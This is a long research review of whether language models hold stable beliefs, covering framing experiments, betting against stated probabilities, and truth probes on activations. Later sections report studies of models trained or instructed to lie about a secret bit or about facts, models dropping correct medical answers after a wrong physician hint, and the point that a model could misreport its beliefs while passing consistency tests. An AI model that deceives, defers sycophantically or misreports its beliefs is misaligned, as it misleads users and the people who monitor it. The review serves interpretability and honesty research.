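The predictions barely improved when each case had two hidden numbers instead of one, or when more flexible curves replaced the formula. One number per case therefore seems to be enough for these questions. If a model's answers had depended on both its credence and something else that varied from patient to patient, such as caution, a second number should have helped.

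High concordance doesn't rule out a framing effect, however. A wording that lowered every credence by the same amount in log-odds would leave the cases in the same order, so concordance would not change. The cases in the study also ranged from healthy people to older patients with several risk factors, which made them easier to order.

Predicting answers to a wording that the researchers left out is a harder test. For this they replaced the separate a and b for each question with one formula for all three wordings:

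ln(q/(1 − q)) = α + β × [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(t/(1 − t))]

where t is the threshold that the prompt implies. They estimated α and β from two of the wordings and predicted decisions under the third. Because α and β are the same for every wording, they can't absorb a peculiarity of the new one. In the most capable models, the AUROC was still close to 1, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation, even when the domain was new as well. In weaker models, accuracy dropped considerably compared with the first test.

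Smolin and Wilder compared predictions from a model's other 15 answers with predictions from its stated probability alone, counting only concordance above the chance level of 0.5. For example, if the 15 answers gave a concordance of 0.92 and the stated probability gave 0.89, the stated probability would have 0.39/0.42, or 93 percent, of the predictive power of the 15 answers. The figure of over 90 percent for the best models is this ratio. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

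### Thresholds that shift with the wording

A stated probability can predict which patients a model will screen even if the model doesn't follow the instructed rule. To check whether models followed the rule, Smolin and Wilder calculated the latent credence at which each model was equally likely to act or not, and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. Of the three models they show results for, GPT-5.6 Terra's actual thresholds were close to the instructed ones under all three wordings, Qwen3 32B's were further off, and Gemma 3 4B's were furthest.

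The weaker models' thresholds also depended on the wording. They often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since risk aversion could explain it. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities, so the models convert the same underlying quantity to a different scale for each type of question. On this account, a model may give an event a 60 percent chance, refuse a 2:1 bet on it that is favourable by that estimate, and still have a single belief.

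There is another possibility that their method can't exclude. If the bet wording lowers the credence by the same amount d, in log-odds, in every case, then

a + b × [ln(c/(1 − c)) − d] = (a − bd) + b × ln(c/(1 − c))

A drop in credence is indistinguishable from a change in a. A weaker model may therefore require more confidence before it bets, or the betting language may have lowered its confidence in the event. This ambiguity hardly matters for the strongest model, because its thresholds barely moved.

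A more direct way to separate the two is to have the model state its probability and its decision in the same answer. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* with six small open models, three from Gemma 4 and three from Qwen3.5. They turned records from 20 public datasets into short descriptions, such as one of a student who has failed most courses and may drop out. They first obtained the model's probability from the description alone and averaged it over five runs. Then, in a new conversation, they added the costs of acting and not acting, and the model gave a decision and a probability. They used five pairs of costs and framed each pair in eight ways, including as insurance, as trading and as relative error costs.

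When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Their probabilities also differed from those they had given before seeing the costs, by about 0.16 to 0.24 after allowing for sampling noise. Written reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5 and 8 percent in the three models that handled it best, but in most models it didn't remove the shift in probability.

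This supports the worry about Smolin and Wilder's weaker models, since a decision prompt can change the stated probability as well as the rule for acting on it. But only one of the two prompts includes costs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the shift comes from the wording and how much from the stakes.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained models to repeat their original probability and take the action it implied. On wordings absent from training, the shift in probability grew by at most 0.02. But when a whole type of wording was new, models that answered directly still made decisions that contradicted their probabilities 16 to 43 percent of the time. New wording therefore mostly disrupted the step from probability to action in these trained models. Because training taught these models to give a stable number, untrained models may differ.

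### The same model after different reasoning

A model's written reasoning about a case differs from one conversation to the next, so the model may reach different credences from the same facts. Smolin and Wilder measured the effect of this variation in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was, without asking for a number. They then continued from each piece five times, asking for a probability each time, which gave 750 probabilities per model and domain.

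About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case depended on which reasoning text preceded the answer. For example, answers might cluster around 0.2 after one text and around 0.4 after another.

For each case, they then asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still predicted reasonably well the answers given after another piece about the same case. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same piece of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder conclude that instances of a model tend to have similar beliefs because they share its weights, but that it is sometimes useful to attribute different beliefs to them.

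This is another reason to run each prompt many times in framing experiments. A finer test would also give the gain and loss versions the same piece of reasoning. If the answers then agreed, the wording must have been affecting the answers by changing the reasoning.

Reasoning text can carry a decision from one conversation to another. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a maze drawn in text. When they inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's next move tended to follow the inserted text.

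### Whether the agreement needs a belief

Smolin and Wilder's results are the best evidence so far that one credence can account for a capable model's answers to differently worded questions. However, their three wordings don't isolate the effect of framing outcomes as gains or losses. The error-cost wording mentions only costs and the bet offers a possible gain, but the model also decides whether to screen a patient in the first and whether to accept a wager in the second.

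More importantly, the questions are always about whether a patient has kidney disease, never about whether the patient is free of it. The option to act also comes first in every list. A tendency to agree, or to choose the first option, would therefore push every decision in the same direction, and the fitted value of a would absorb it. The inconsistencies that researchers find when they ask about both a claim and its opposite cannot appear here.

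Researchers could easily extend the design to gain-loss framing. Half of the questions could describe the chance that an operation succeeds, and half the chance that it fails. Researchers would infer the latent credence from answers to the first half and use it to predict answers to the second, with the same formula for both.

The other difficulty is that every question about a patient includes the same profile. A simple program could answer all 16 questions by adding up points for age, diabetes and high blood pressure, recalculating the total each time. Its answers would fit a single latent number extremely well, but we wouldn't say that it had a belief about the patient. Two doctors who follow the same guidelines would also give similar answers about the same patient. So agreement between a model's answers may come partly from the profile and partly from how the model interprets it. One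 check would be to infer the latent number from one model's answers and use it to predict a different model's decisions. If it predicted those decisions nearly as well as the first model's own, most of the agreement would be due to the profiles.

Smolin and Wilder anticipate part of this objection. They say they evaluate belief purely as a tool for prediction, and that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models have beliefs. They don't try to settle whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. They defend the word "belief" by pointing to the simple link between the latent number and very different kinds of answer, and to successful predictions for new wordings and domains, which an ordinary statistical predictor trained on old answers would not provide.

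How far this reply succeeds depends on what a belief is. An interpretationist, who thinks beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour, can accept a credence that the model works out afresh each time. On this view, the points program still isn't a believer, for the same reason that a thermometer isn't. Someone who thinks a belief is a lasting internal state needs more evidence, because the study would have had the same results if only a method for assessing patients persisted between conversations.

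In the experiment with shared reasoning, every conversation about a patient used the same profile, but answers agreed better when they also followed the same reasoning, so the profile isn't the only source of agreement. However, the model can read this reasoning. If it includes "this patient is at low risk", that sentence alone could make the later answers agree. The extra agreement is therefore evidence of a judgement formed within the conversation, but only weak evidence of a credence stored in the weights.

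### Betting against a stated probability

Other researchers have found a much poorer match between what models say and what they do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first measured each model's confidence about questions that opened on the forecasting site Metaculus after the models' training data ended. In a separate conversation, they gave the model $100 to bet, showed it the market's probability, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

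Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.80 and the market gives it 0.60. A ticket that costs $0.60 and pays $1 if the event happens is worth $0.80 to the model, so it should bet on the event. Each model chose the side its stated confidence favoured at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side in most cases. The bets were still fairly stable, so something consistent was guiding them, but it didn't match the stated confidence. When Pal and colleagues changed how much the model was supposed to value additional money, the correlation between the directions of its bets was about 0.9.

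Bets on the wrong side are hard to explain even if the model sensibly revised its credence after seeing the market's probability, which was new information. A forecaster who moves from 0.80 partway towards 0.60 still thinks the ticket is underpriced, and one who moves all the way has no reason to prefer either side.

More likely, some models bet on whichever outcome they thought more probable and ignored the price. With a credence of 0.30 and a market probability of 0.10, the profitable bet is on the event, but such a model would bet against it. That bet would count as a mismatch even though it depended on the model's credence. Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could do the task by having them bet on a fair coin, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models did so perfectly. That check can't reveal this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more probable.

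Pal and colleagues also ran two experiments without prices. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool when unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should search more often, and back down more often, when its confidence is low. They measured this with a rank correlation, in which 1 is perfect consistency. The scores were mostly positive but moderate, and a few were near zero. For example, Mistral Small's stated confidence barely predicted when it would search.

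Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both probably contribute. The first is that their methods for measuring confidence don't capture the belief that the model acts on. Different methods gave different degrees of consistency, so they can't all measure the same quantity equally well. This explanation fits the view that models have a stable credence but distort it when expressing it. The second is that models have no fixed internal confidence for their decisions to depend on, which fits the view that there is no stable credence.

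These findings conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they seem to. Smolin and Wilder allowed each kind of question its own threshold, while Pal and colleagues' betting test counted any bet on the wrong side as a failure. Smolin and Wilder's models also reasoned before every answer, whereas some of Pal and colleagues' confidence figures came from the probabilities of the letters "T" and "F" in a one-letter answer. Li and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3.8-27B showed how far first-token and written probabilities can differ in one model. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) also points out that Pal and colleagues measured confidence in a static setting and behaviour in an interactive one.

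Studies disagree about whether more capable models are more coherent. Smolin and Wilder found that they were. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with performance on the task but only 0.17 with calibration, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only seven models. All seven are older than GPT-5.6 Terra, so the results don't show that today's strongest models bet against their own forecasts.

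### When decisions follow stated confidence

How well a model's actions match its confidence seems to depend on how the model has to use that confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that when models decided whether to take on paid contracts, their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they reported. The analysis assumed only that a model preferred more money to less, so a cautious model could count as rational even if it didn't maximize expected profit.

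*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models stop answering as the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 0 to 100. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 100, and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 100/101, or about 99 percent. The models' stated confidence was informative about whether they were right, but they mostly kept answering and lost many points when penalties were high. In terms of the formula at the start of this section, a model can have a usable credence and still fail to raise its threshold when the penalty rises.

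Okcu and colleagues found the same kind of failure in the maze. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. The researchers also estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best move, given where it seemed to believe it was and how much it seemed to value each square. This loss fell from 0.47 to 0.27 after the model reasoned, though its position became harder to read from its activations. The estimate is rough because the inferred values predicted only 45 percent of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four directions.

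Even a close match doesn't show that the stated probability, or the credence it reports, guides the action. A model could decide first and then report a confidence that suits the decision. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives some support for this possibility. For Gemma 3 on a set of factual questions, one measure of confidence differed greatly between questions the model chose to answer and questions it declined (an effect size of 0.351 on a scale from 0 to 1), but hardly at all between right and wrong answers (0.002). Smolin and Wilder's main experiment asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the model could not adjust its probability to a decision it had already written. An inclination to act could still influence both.

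### Testing a stated probability without knowing the model's values

Comparing a stated probability with a decision usually requires an assumption about what the model values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They prove that if a stated probability is the belief behind an agent's decisions, two things follow whatever the agent values, even if its choices are partly random:

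- Sufficiency: once we know the stated probability, the agent's decision tells us nothing more about what is true.
- Monotonicity: as the stated probability of a disease rises, the agent's choices shift towards actions that are better if the disease is present.

A model might give each of 100 patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease, then diagnose it in 50 of them. If 25 of the diagnosed patients turn out to have the disease but only 5 of the others do, sufficiency fails, because the model used information in its decisions that it left out of its probabilities.

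Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, but usually not by much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5 to 6 percent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 percent for Llama. Monotonicity clearly held in nine combinations, was borderline in six, and failed only for Llama on infant fever.

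They also changed the reason for giving a probability by telling the model, in one version of the prompt, that its answer would receive a score that rewards honest probabilities. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the answers changed about as much as they did between repeated runs of the ordinary prompt, while Llama's changed considerably more. This is closer to a framing test than the rest of the study, although it changed the purpose of the question rather than the description of the disease.

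The sufficiency failures are weaker evidence against a single credence than they might seem, because rounding can produce them. Suppose a model's credences for two patients are 0.25 and 0.35, but it states both as 0.30. It will diagnose the second patient more often, and if its credences are at all accurate, the second patient is also more likely to be ill. The decision then contains information that the stated number lacks, even though both come from the same credence. Random error in the stated number would have the same effect.

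Smolin and Wilder's data allow a fairer test, because a credence inferred from 16 answers contains less rounding and random error than a single stated probability. When they used the inferred credence instead, the decisions of highly capable models contained little additional information, less than 5 percent of the rate at which the event occurred. The inferred credence is based partly on the decision being tested, which makes this result somewhat easier to obtain, but that decision is only one of the 16 answers.

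Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the belief it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to falsify the model's report, since a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass both.

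## What truth probes read when the wording or the answer changes

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether they match what the model has computed. A truth probe gives them a separate reading, taken from the model's activations. If the model has a stable credence and distorts it only when it produces the answer, this reading should stay the same while the answers change. In many experiments the reading has changed too, but the way researchers trained the probe can explain much of that change.

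### Early probes, with and without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a way to train a probe without telling it which statements are true. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe gives the two sentences the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises violations of complement consistency, and the second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann report that the probe's accuracy was often above 80 percent and tended to be slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. This fits the distortion view, because it suggests that a model can represent a statement as true and still answer that it is false. But accuracy was just 62.1 percent on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same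 basic design as today's chatbots.

In a 2023 study, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used 6,084 statements labelled true or false, on six topics including animals, chemical elements and inventions. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then presented evidence that a simple linear probe can separate true statements from false ones, and that a truth direction found with one topic also works for other topics and sentence structures.

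Levinstein and Herrmann warn that the numbers these probes produce are not the model's credences. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by consulting an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster can make accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe those predictions and would not invest based on them. Similarly, a probe is trained to extract accurate predictions from the activations, whether or not the model itself uses those predictions.

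Another problem with the method of Burns and colleagues is that training pushes the probe towards extreme numbers even when the model is unsure. Suppose a model's credences in a claim and its negation are 0.60 and 0.40. A probe that output those numbers would have a loss of 0.16, but one that output 0.99 and 0.01 would have a loss of 0.0001. Training also pushes the two outputs to add up to one, so the probe can satisfy complement consistency even if the model's own credences don't.

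### Negated sentences

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both kinds of probe for LLaMA 30B, a Meta model from 2023, and tested them on sentences containing "not". The table shows the accuracy of the labelled kind at layer 56 of 60. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Topic of the test statements | Plain statements (%) | Negated, with no negations in training (%) | Negated, after training on negations about the other topic (%) |
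|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Companies | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

Probes trained without negated sentences did worse than chance in five of the six combinations of topic and layer. Adding negated sentences about the other topic helped only a little, even though the training set now also included the un-negated versions of the test statements.

The probes trained without labels were between 50 and 57 percent accurate. At layer 56, they gave sentences without "not" an average score of 0.990 and sentences with "not" an average score of 0.012. These averages add up to almost exactly one, but the probes had learned to detect the word "not".

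Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply that these failures come from the model rather than the probe. They trained four types of probe on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions, across six topics and eight Llama models. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four of the six in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the more capable models, all four types performed about equally well, which suggests that the model mattered more than probe design.

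Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes weren't creating the pattern. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the probes' AUROC on plain statements fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 on the negated statements as a success, which is a low bar for claiming that a model represents truth consistently.

The layer matters as well. Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that activations contain two truth-related directions, a general one and one that depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, give the formula as

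h = μ + τG + τpP

Here h is the list of activations for a statement, and μ is the average of these lists for its topic. τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is the general direction, and P is the direction that depends on negation.

In plain sentences, true and false statements differ by 2(G + P), so a simple probe trained on them learns the direction G + P. In negated sentences, they differ by 2(G − P). The probe's score for a true negated sentence therefore exceeds its score for a false one by

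(G + P) · 2(G − P) = 2(|G|² − |P|²)

If P is longer than G, this number is negative and the probe ranks negated sentences backwards, but if G is longer, the probe ranks them correctly.

This fits Poulis and colleagues' results for the city statements across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, where their probes ranked negated sentences backwards, the negation-dependent direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10 percent. At layer 12 each explained about 33 percent, and in the middle layers, where the probes recovered, the general direction explained the larger share.

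Bao and colleagues probed their two 8B models at layers 12 and 13, so some of the failures they attribute to those models may come from probing layers that are too early. That can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed only late layers (52, 56 and 60 of 60). Their model's age and limited ability are a better explanation.

### Why a change in the reading need not be a change in belief

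In Bürger's formula, G stays the same whether or not a sentence contains "not". The model could therefore represent the truth of both kinds of sentence equally well while a probe trained on only one kind misreads the other. Framing could cause the same problem if the activations also contained a direction that depends on gain or loss wording. A probe trained on sentences like "the bridge survived the flood" might then misread "the bridge collapsed in the flood". Training the probe on both wordings would rule out this explanation for its errors.

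A change of prompt can also shift every reading by the same amount. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their truth probe on plain sentences but used it on text in a chat format. Its score for separating true statements from false ones was still close to the best a probe could reach in that format, about 0.98. The readings had only shifted by a constant amount, so Sturgeon and colleagues compare differences between readings and don't interpret single values.

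Suppose a probe gives a claim a reading of 0.70, and a new format lowers the input to the sigmoid function σ by 0.85 for every statement. The claim's reading falls to 0.50. Someone who treated the reading as a credence would see a framing effect of 20 percentage points, even though the order of the statements hadn't changed. Researchers can detect such a shift by running the probe on statements with known answers in both formats.

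Sometimes the truth direction itself changes with the wording. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost at right angles in many layers. Probes trained on bare statements did much worse at some layers when the question was present. Results were similar when the researchers replaced the colon at the end of the prompt with a full stop, so the final character didn't cause the change.

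Two directions at right angles can both separate true from false, because a model may encode the same information more than once. The experiment therefore shows that the best direction for detecting truth depends on the task, but it doesn't show that the model's belief about Paris changed. When instructions to judge a statement were worded differently, the resulting directions were closely aligned. This is encouraging for tests of framing, since the gain and loss versions of a question both ask for a judgement.

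Rewording questions can be enough to make a probe fail. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) identified an "honesty direction" in five models, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The direction's score was at least 0.9997 on questions phrased like those in training, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the researchers replaced words, restructured sentences, or translated the questions into another language and back. The direction therefore mostly tracked how the questions were phrased.

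*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports much greater stability. The researchers phrased correct and incorrect answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions in five ways each. In the part of Qwen2-7B's activation space that best separated correct from incorrect answers, phrasing accounted for only 5.4 percent of the variation. But the paraphrases only added openings such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put" to otherwise unchanged answers. The researchers had also chosen this part of the space because it separated the answers by correctness, so correctness was bound to account for much of the variation there. The two results are compatible if probes are less sensitive to a new opening phrase than to a reworded question.

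*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested three kinds of probe on four models and found that irrelevant context also had a considerable effect on where a sentence fell along the truth direction. The study provides some evidence that models use these directions, since shifting a premise along the direction also moved related conclusions along it. A probe's reading can therefore reflect both truth and something else, and a change in the reading alone isn't enough to tell which of them changed.

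### A wrong hint from a doctor

Changing a model's answer while leaving the question alone tests the distortion view more directly. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. To push the models toward a wrong answer, some prompts added a hint that a person with a certain level of training believed it, such as B when the correct answer was C.

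On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a wrong hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy to 15 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 percent in Qwen3-8B and 34 percent in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint lowered accuracy less when it came from a less qualified person, and least when it came from a first-year medical student.

Joswin and colleagues then used the logit lens to look for where the hint took effect. This method applies a model's last step to an earlier layer to show which answer the model would give if the computation stopped there. In Gemma, the hint had little visible effect until layer 28 of 42, where the hinted letter became more probable than the correct one.

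The researchers trained probes to read the correct letter from the model's activations on prompts without hints, then tested them on prompts with the physician's hint to see whether the correct answer was still present. On questions where the hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05 in the later layers. Both a linear probe and a more flexible one failed, and the researchers conclude that the hint had erased the correct answer from the activations.

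If this is right, it is a problem for the distortion view, because the model would no longer hold a correct belief behind its wrong answer. But a probe that had lost its signal should score about 0.25, the accuracy of guessing among four letters. A score of 0.05 means the probe was consistently choosing wrong letters. Joswin and colleagues infer that the hinted answer had taken the correct answer's place and that the probe was now reading it. The probe may instead have been reading the model's intended answer all along.

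### When truth and the answer coincide

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The two bit values and two claimed roles give four possible cases.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Label for "truth" | Label for "the answer to give" |
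|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The truth label and the answer label are identical whenever an ally asks. Training a truth probe on only those cases is the same procedure as training an answer probe and produces the same weights, so the training data cannot show whether the result is a truth probe or an answer probe.

When a rival asks, the truth labels and the answer labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two always add up to one. An AUROC of 0.01 for the truth is therefore the same result as an AUROC of 0.99 for the answer.

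Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals in every test case. Each prompt assigned new letters to 0 and 1 so that the answer wasn't tied to a particular symbol. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on the same activations. That low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

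The second probe can't have produced this result just by combining the answer with who was asking. A linear probe adds up weighted features. If those were its only two features, its scores for "ally, answer 0" and "rival, answer 1" would have the same sum as its scores for "ally, answer 1" and "rival, answer 0", whatever the weights. But the secret bit is 0 in both of the first pair and 1 in both of the second, so a truth probe has to score both cases in the second pair higher, which is impossible if the sums are equal. The activations must therefore have contained something more directly related to the bit.

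The probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt, which states the bit outright. Jayabahu therefore also made the model infer the bit from a comparison, such as whether one queue was shorter than another. In a Gemma model that he instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe was no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. This delay suggests that the probe was reading a result the model had computed. But this model lied to rivals only part of the time, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the most striking case.

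The comparison is also limited because the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only one, and Jayabahu did not test the two with equal numbers. Training on allies alone doesn't always produce a reversed reading. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-only probe still tracked the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Even when a probe can read the truth from a model's activations, the model may not use that information, and use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for a belief-like representation. Jayabahu tried to change the answers by adding each probe's direction to the activations. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding the mixed probe's direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000. In a Gemma model that followed instructions to lie, when the bit was 1, adding the ally-only direction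 moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals between 16 and 93 percent, compared with 37 to 52 percent for the mixed direction. The mixed direction had less influence on the model's answers even though it was better for reading the truth.

### Whether this explains the apparent erasure

The medical experiment has the same structure. When a model answers a question correctly without a hint, the correct letter is also the letter it is about to give. If Joswin and colleagues trained their probes only on such questions, the two always matched. The ambiguity would remain even if they included questions the models got wrong. On those questions, a model's activations may contain little information about the correct letter, so the easiest way for a probe to be right most of the time would still be to read the letter the model is about to give.

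When a physician's hint changes the answer, the letter the model is about to give is wrong by definition. A probe that read this letter perfectly would identify the correct answer 0 percent of the time, close to the observed 5 percent. The more flexible probe has the same problem because it learned from the same labels. The logit lens doesn't help, since it also shows which answer the model currently favors.

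Another result in the paper fits this reading. For each question, Joswin and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations with and without the physician's hint. Adding this difference to the activations for the prompt without the hint switched 63 to 82 percent of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average difference across all questions switched at most 7 percent, about as many as a random change. They conclude that the effect of authority depends on the content of each question. But if the hinted letter varied between questions, averaging would also cancel out a simple signal such as "answer B".

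One of their examples is evidence against complete erasure. A patient with diabetes had gone three days without insulin, and Gemma had to predict four values in the urine. When asked to reason first, both with and without the hint, it correctly derived that acidity would make the pH and bicarbonate low and the ammonium high. With the hint, it then chose an option that listed bicarbonate as high. The knowledge it needed was still available, at least when the model could write out its reasoning. In the main experiment it had to answer with a single letter, so the example doesn't show what the activations contained there.

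The confound could therefore explain the probe's collapse, but Jayabahu's results don't prove that it does. His model could copy the secret bit from the prompt, whereas a medical model has to work out the correct letter, and a strong hint might interfere with that.

A new probe could test whether hints erase the correct answer. It would be trained on prompts with and without hints, each labelled with the correct letter. If it could still identify the correct answer on new questions where the model had followed the hint, the answer was not erased. If it could not, the case for erasure would be much stronger. Some of the hints would have to be right, because if all were wrong, a probe could reach 33 percent accuracy instead of 25 by excluding the hinted letter and picking at random from the other three, without any medical knowledge.

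### Instructions to lie

Long and colleagues come to the opposite conclusion about models told to lie. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether factual statements were true or false, and told them to be honest, told them to be deceptive, or gave neither instruction. With the deceptive prompt, Llama's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from about 97 percent to 10 percent, and Gemma's from 98 to 16 percent.

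Linear probes predicted the instructed answer well under all three prompts, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the models still represent the facts and reverse the answer late in processing, though they acknowledge that their probes can't prove this. If they are right, instructed lying is a clear case of a model forming a correct judgement and then misreporting it.

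But their probes also fail to separate truth from the answer. In the honest condition, the instructed answer always matches the truth. In the deceptive condition, it is always the reverse, so any probe that predicts one also predicts the other once we swap its labels. We would therefore expect high accuracy in either condition whether the model still represents the truth or represents only the answer it is about to give. A single probe that predicted the instructed answer in both conditions would be tracking the answer rather than the truth.

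Their other measurements don't fit well with a change that happens only at a late stage. On statements about cities, the activations under honest and deceptive prompts diverged sharply around layers 10 to 15 of Llama's 32 layers. Some of this difference may reflect the instruction itself, since the prompts contain words like "honest" and "dishonest". Jayabahu's mixed probe is better evidence that a model can still represent the truth while lying, because he trained it on cases where the answer differed from the truth.

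The same ambiguity affects the question "Is the following correct?" in Poulis and colleagues' experiment. At the end of that prompt the model is about to give a verdict, which for simple facts will usually match the truth. The new direction that appears there may be closer to "I am about to answer yes" than to "this statement is true". Adding the question also made probes trained on arithmetic work better on facts. Those trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without an instruction, but averaged 0.96 when the prompt included an instruction. A shared signal for the coming verdict would explain this improvement just as well as a shared signal for truth would.

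### Probes on framed prompts

No published study appears to have tested a truth probe on matched gain and loss wordings of the same claim. Several have looked at activations under other kinds of framing, but they measured how the activations reflect the prompt, the choice or the style of the answer.

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two open models multiple-choice questions that asked either which options were correct or which were incorrect. They added a token with no meaning of its own to the end of each prompt and recorded its activations. The two wordings were hard to tell apart in the early layers but clearly separate in the middle ones. This separation would be expected even in a model with one fixed opinion, because the prompts ask for opposite lists and so require different answers.

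Gao and colleagues then swapped the token's activations between the two prompts without changing the text. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and the overlap between the questions that a model got right under each wording rose by 1.2 to 5.3 points. The swapped activations therefore influence the answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether they contain a judgement about the options, the instruction or both.

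In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied which values a description emphasised, whether it focused on short-term or long-term consequences, and how vivid it was. Decisions changed in 28.6 percent of cases on average. With the value-based framing, the three main models changed 36 to 47 percent of their decisions, compared with 18 to 22 percent after an ordinary paraphrase. Using the logit lens, they found that cases where the decision changed diverged from the others in the middle to final layers.

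This does not establish that framing acts after the model has judged the facts. The logit lens measures how far a layer favours each answer, and a model may settle on its answer only in later layers, whatever caused the change. The method could miss an earlier change in how likely the model thinks an outcome is until that change began to affect the choice.

Near-perfect probe accuracy can also be misleading if the prompts differ in an obvious way. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut, such as relying on similar past cases, with prompts that discouraged it. Probes told the two apart with an average accuracy of 97.8 percent. But one version called such cases "reliable indicators" and the other denied that they reliably predict anything, so a probe could succeed by detecting what the prompt stated.

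In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) measured how much of such a signal comes from surface wording. They wrote 653 messages about mild emotional distress in six versions each. In one version a person might say that they felt unsettled, and in another a clinical note might report the same about a patient. Seven small open models replied, and the researchers classified each reply by how far it read hidden meanings into the message. They trained probes to predict this classification from the models' activations.

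| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe with shuffled labels | 0.50–0.52 |
| Counts of words and word pairs in the prompt | 0.89–0.94 |
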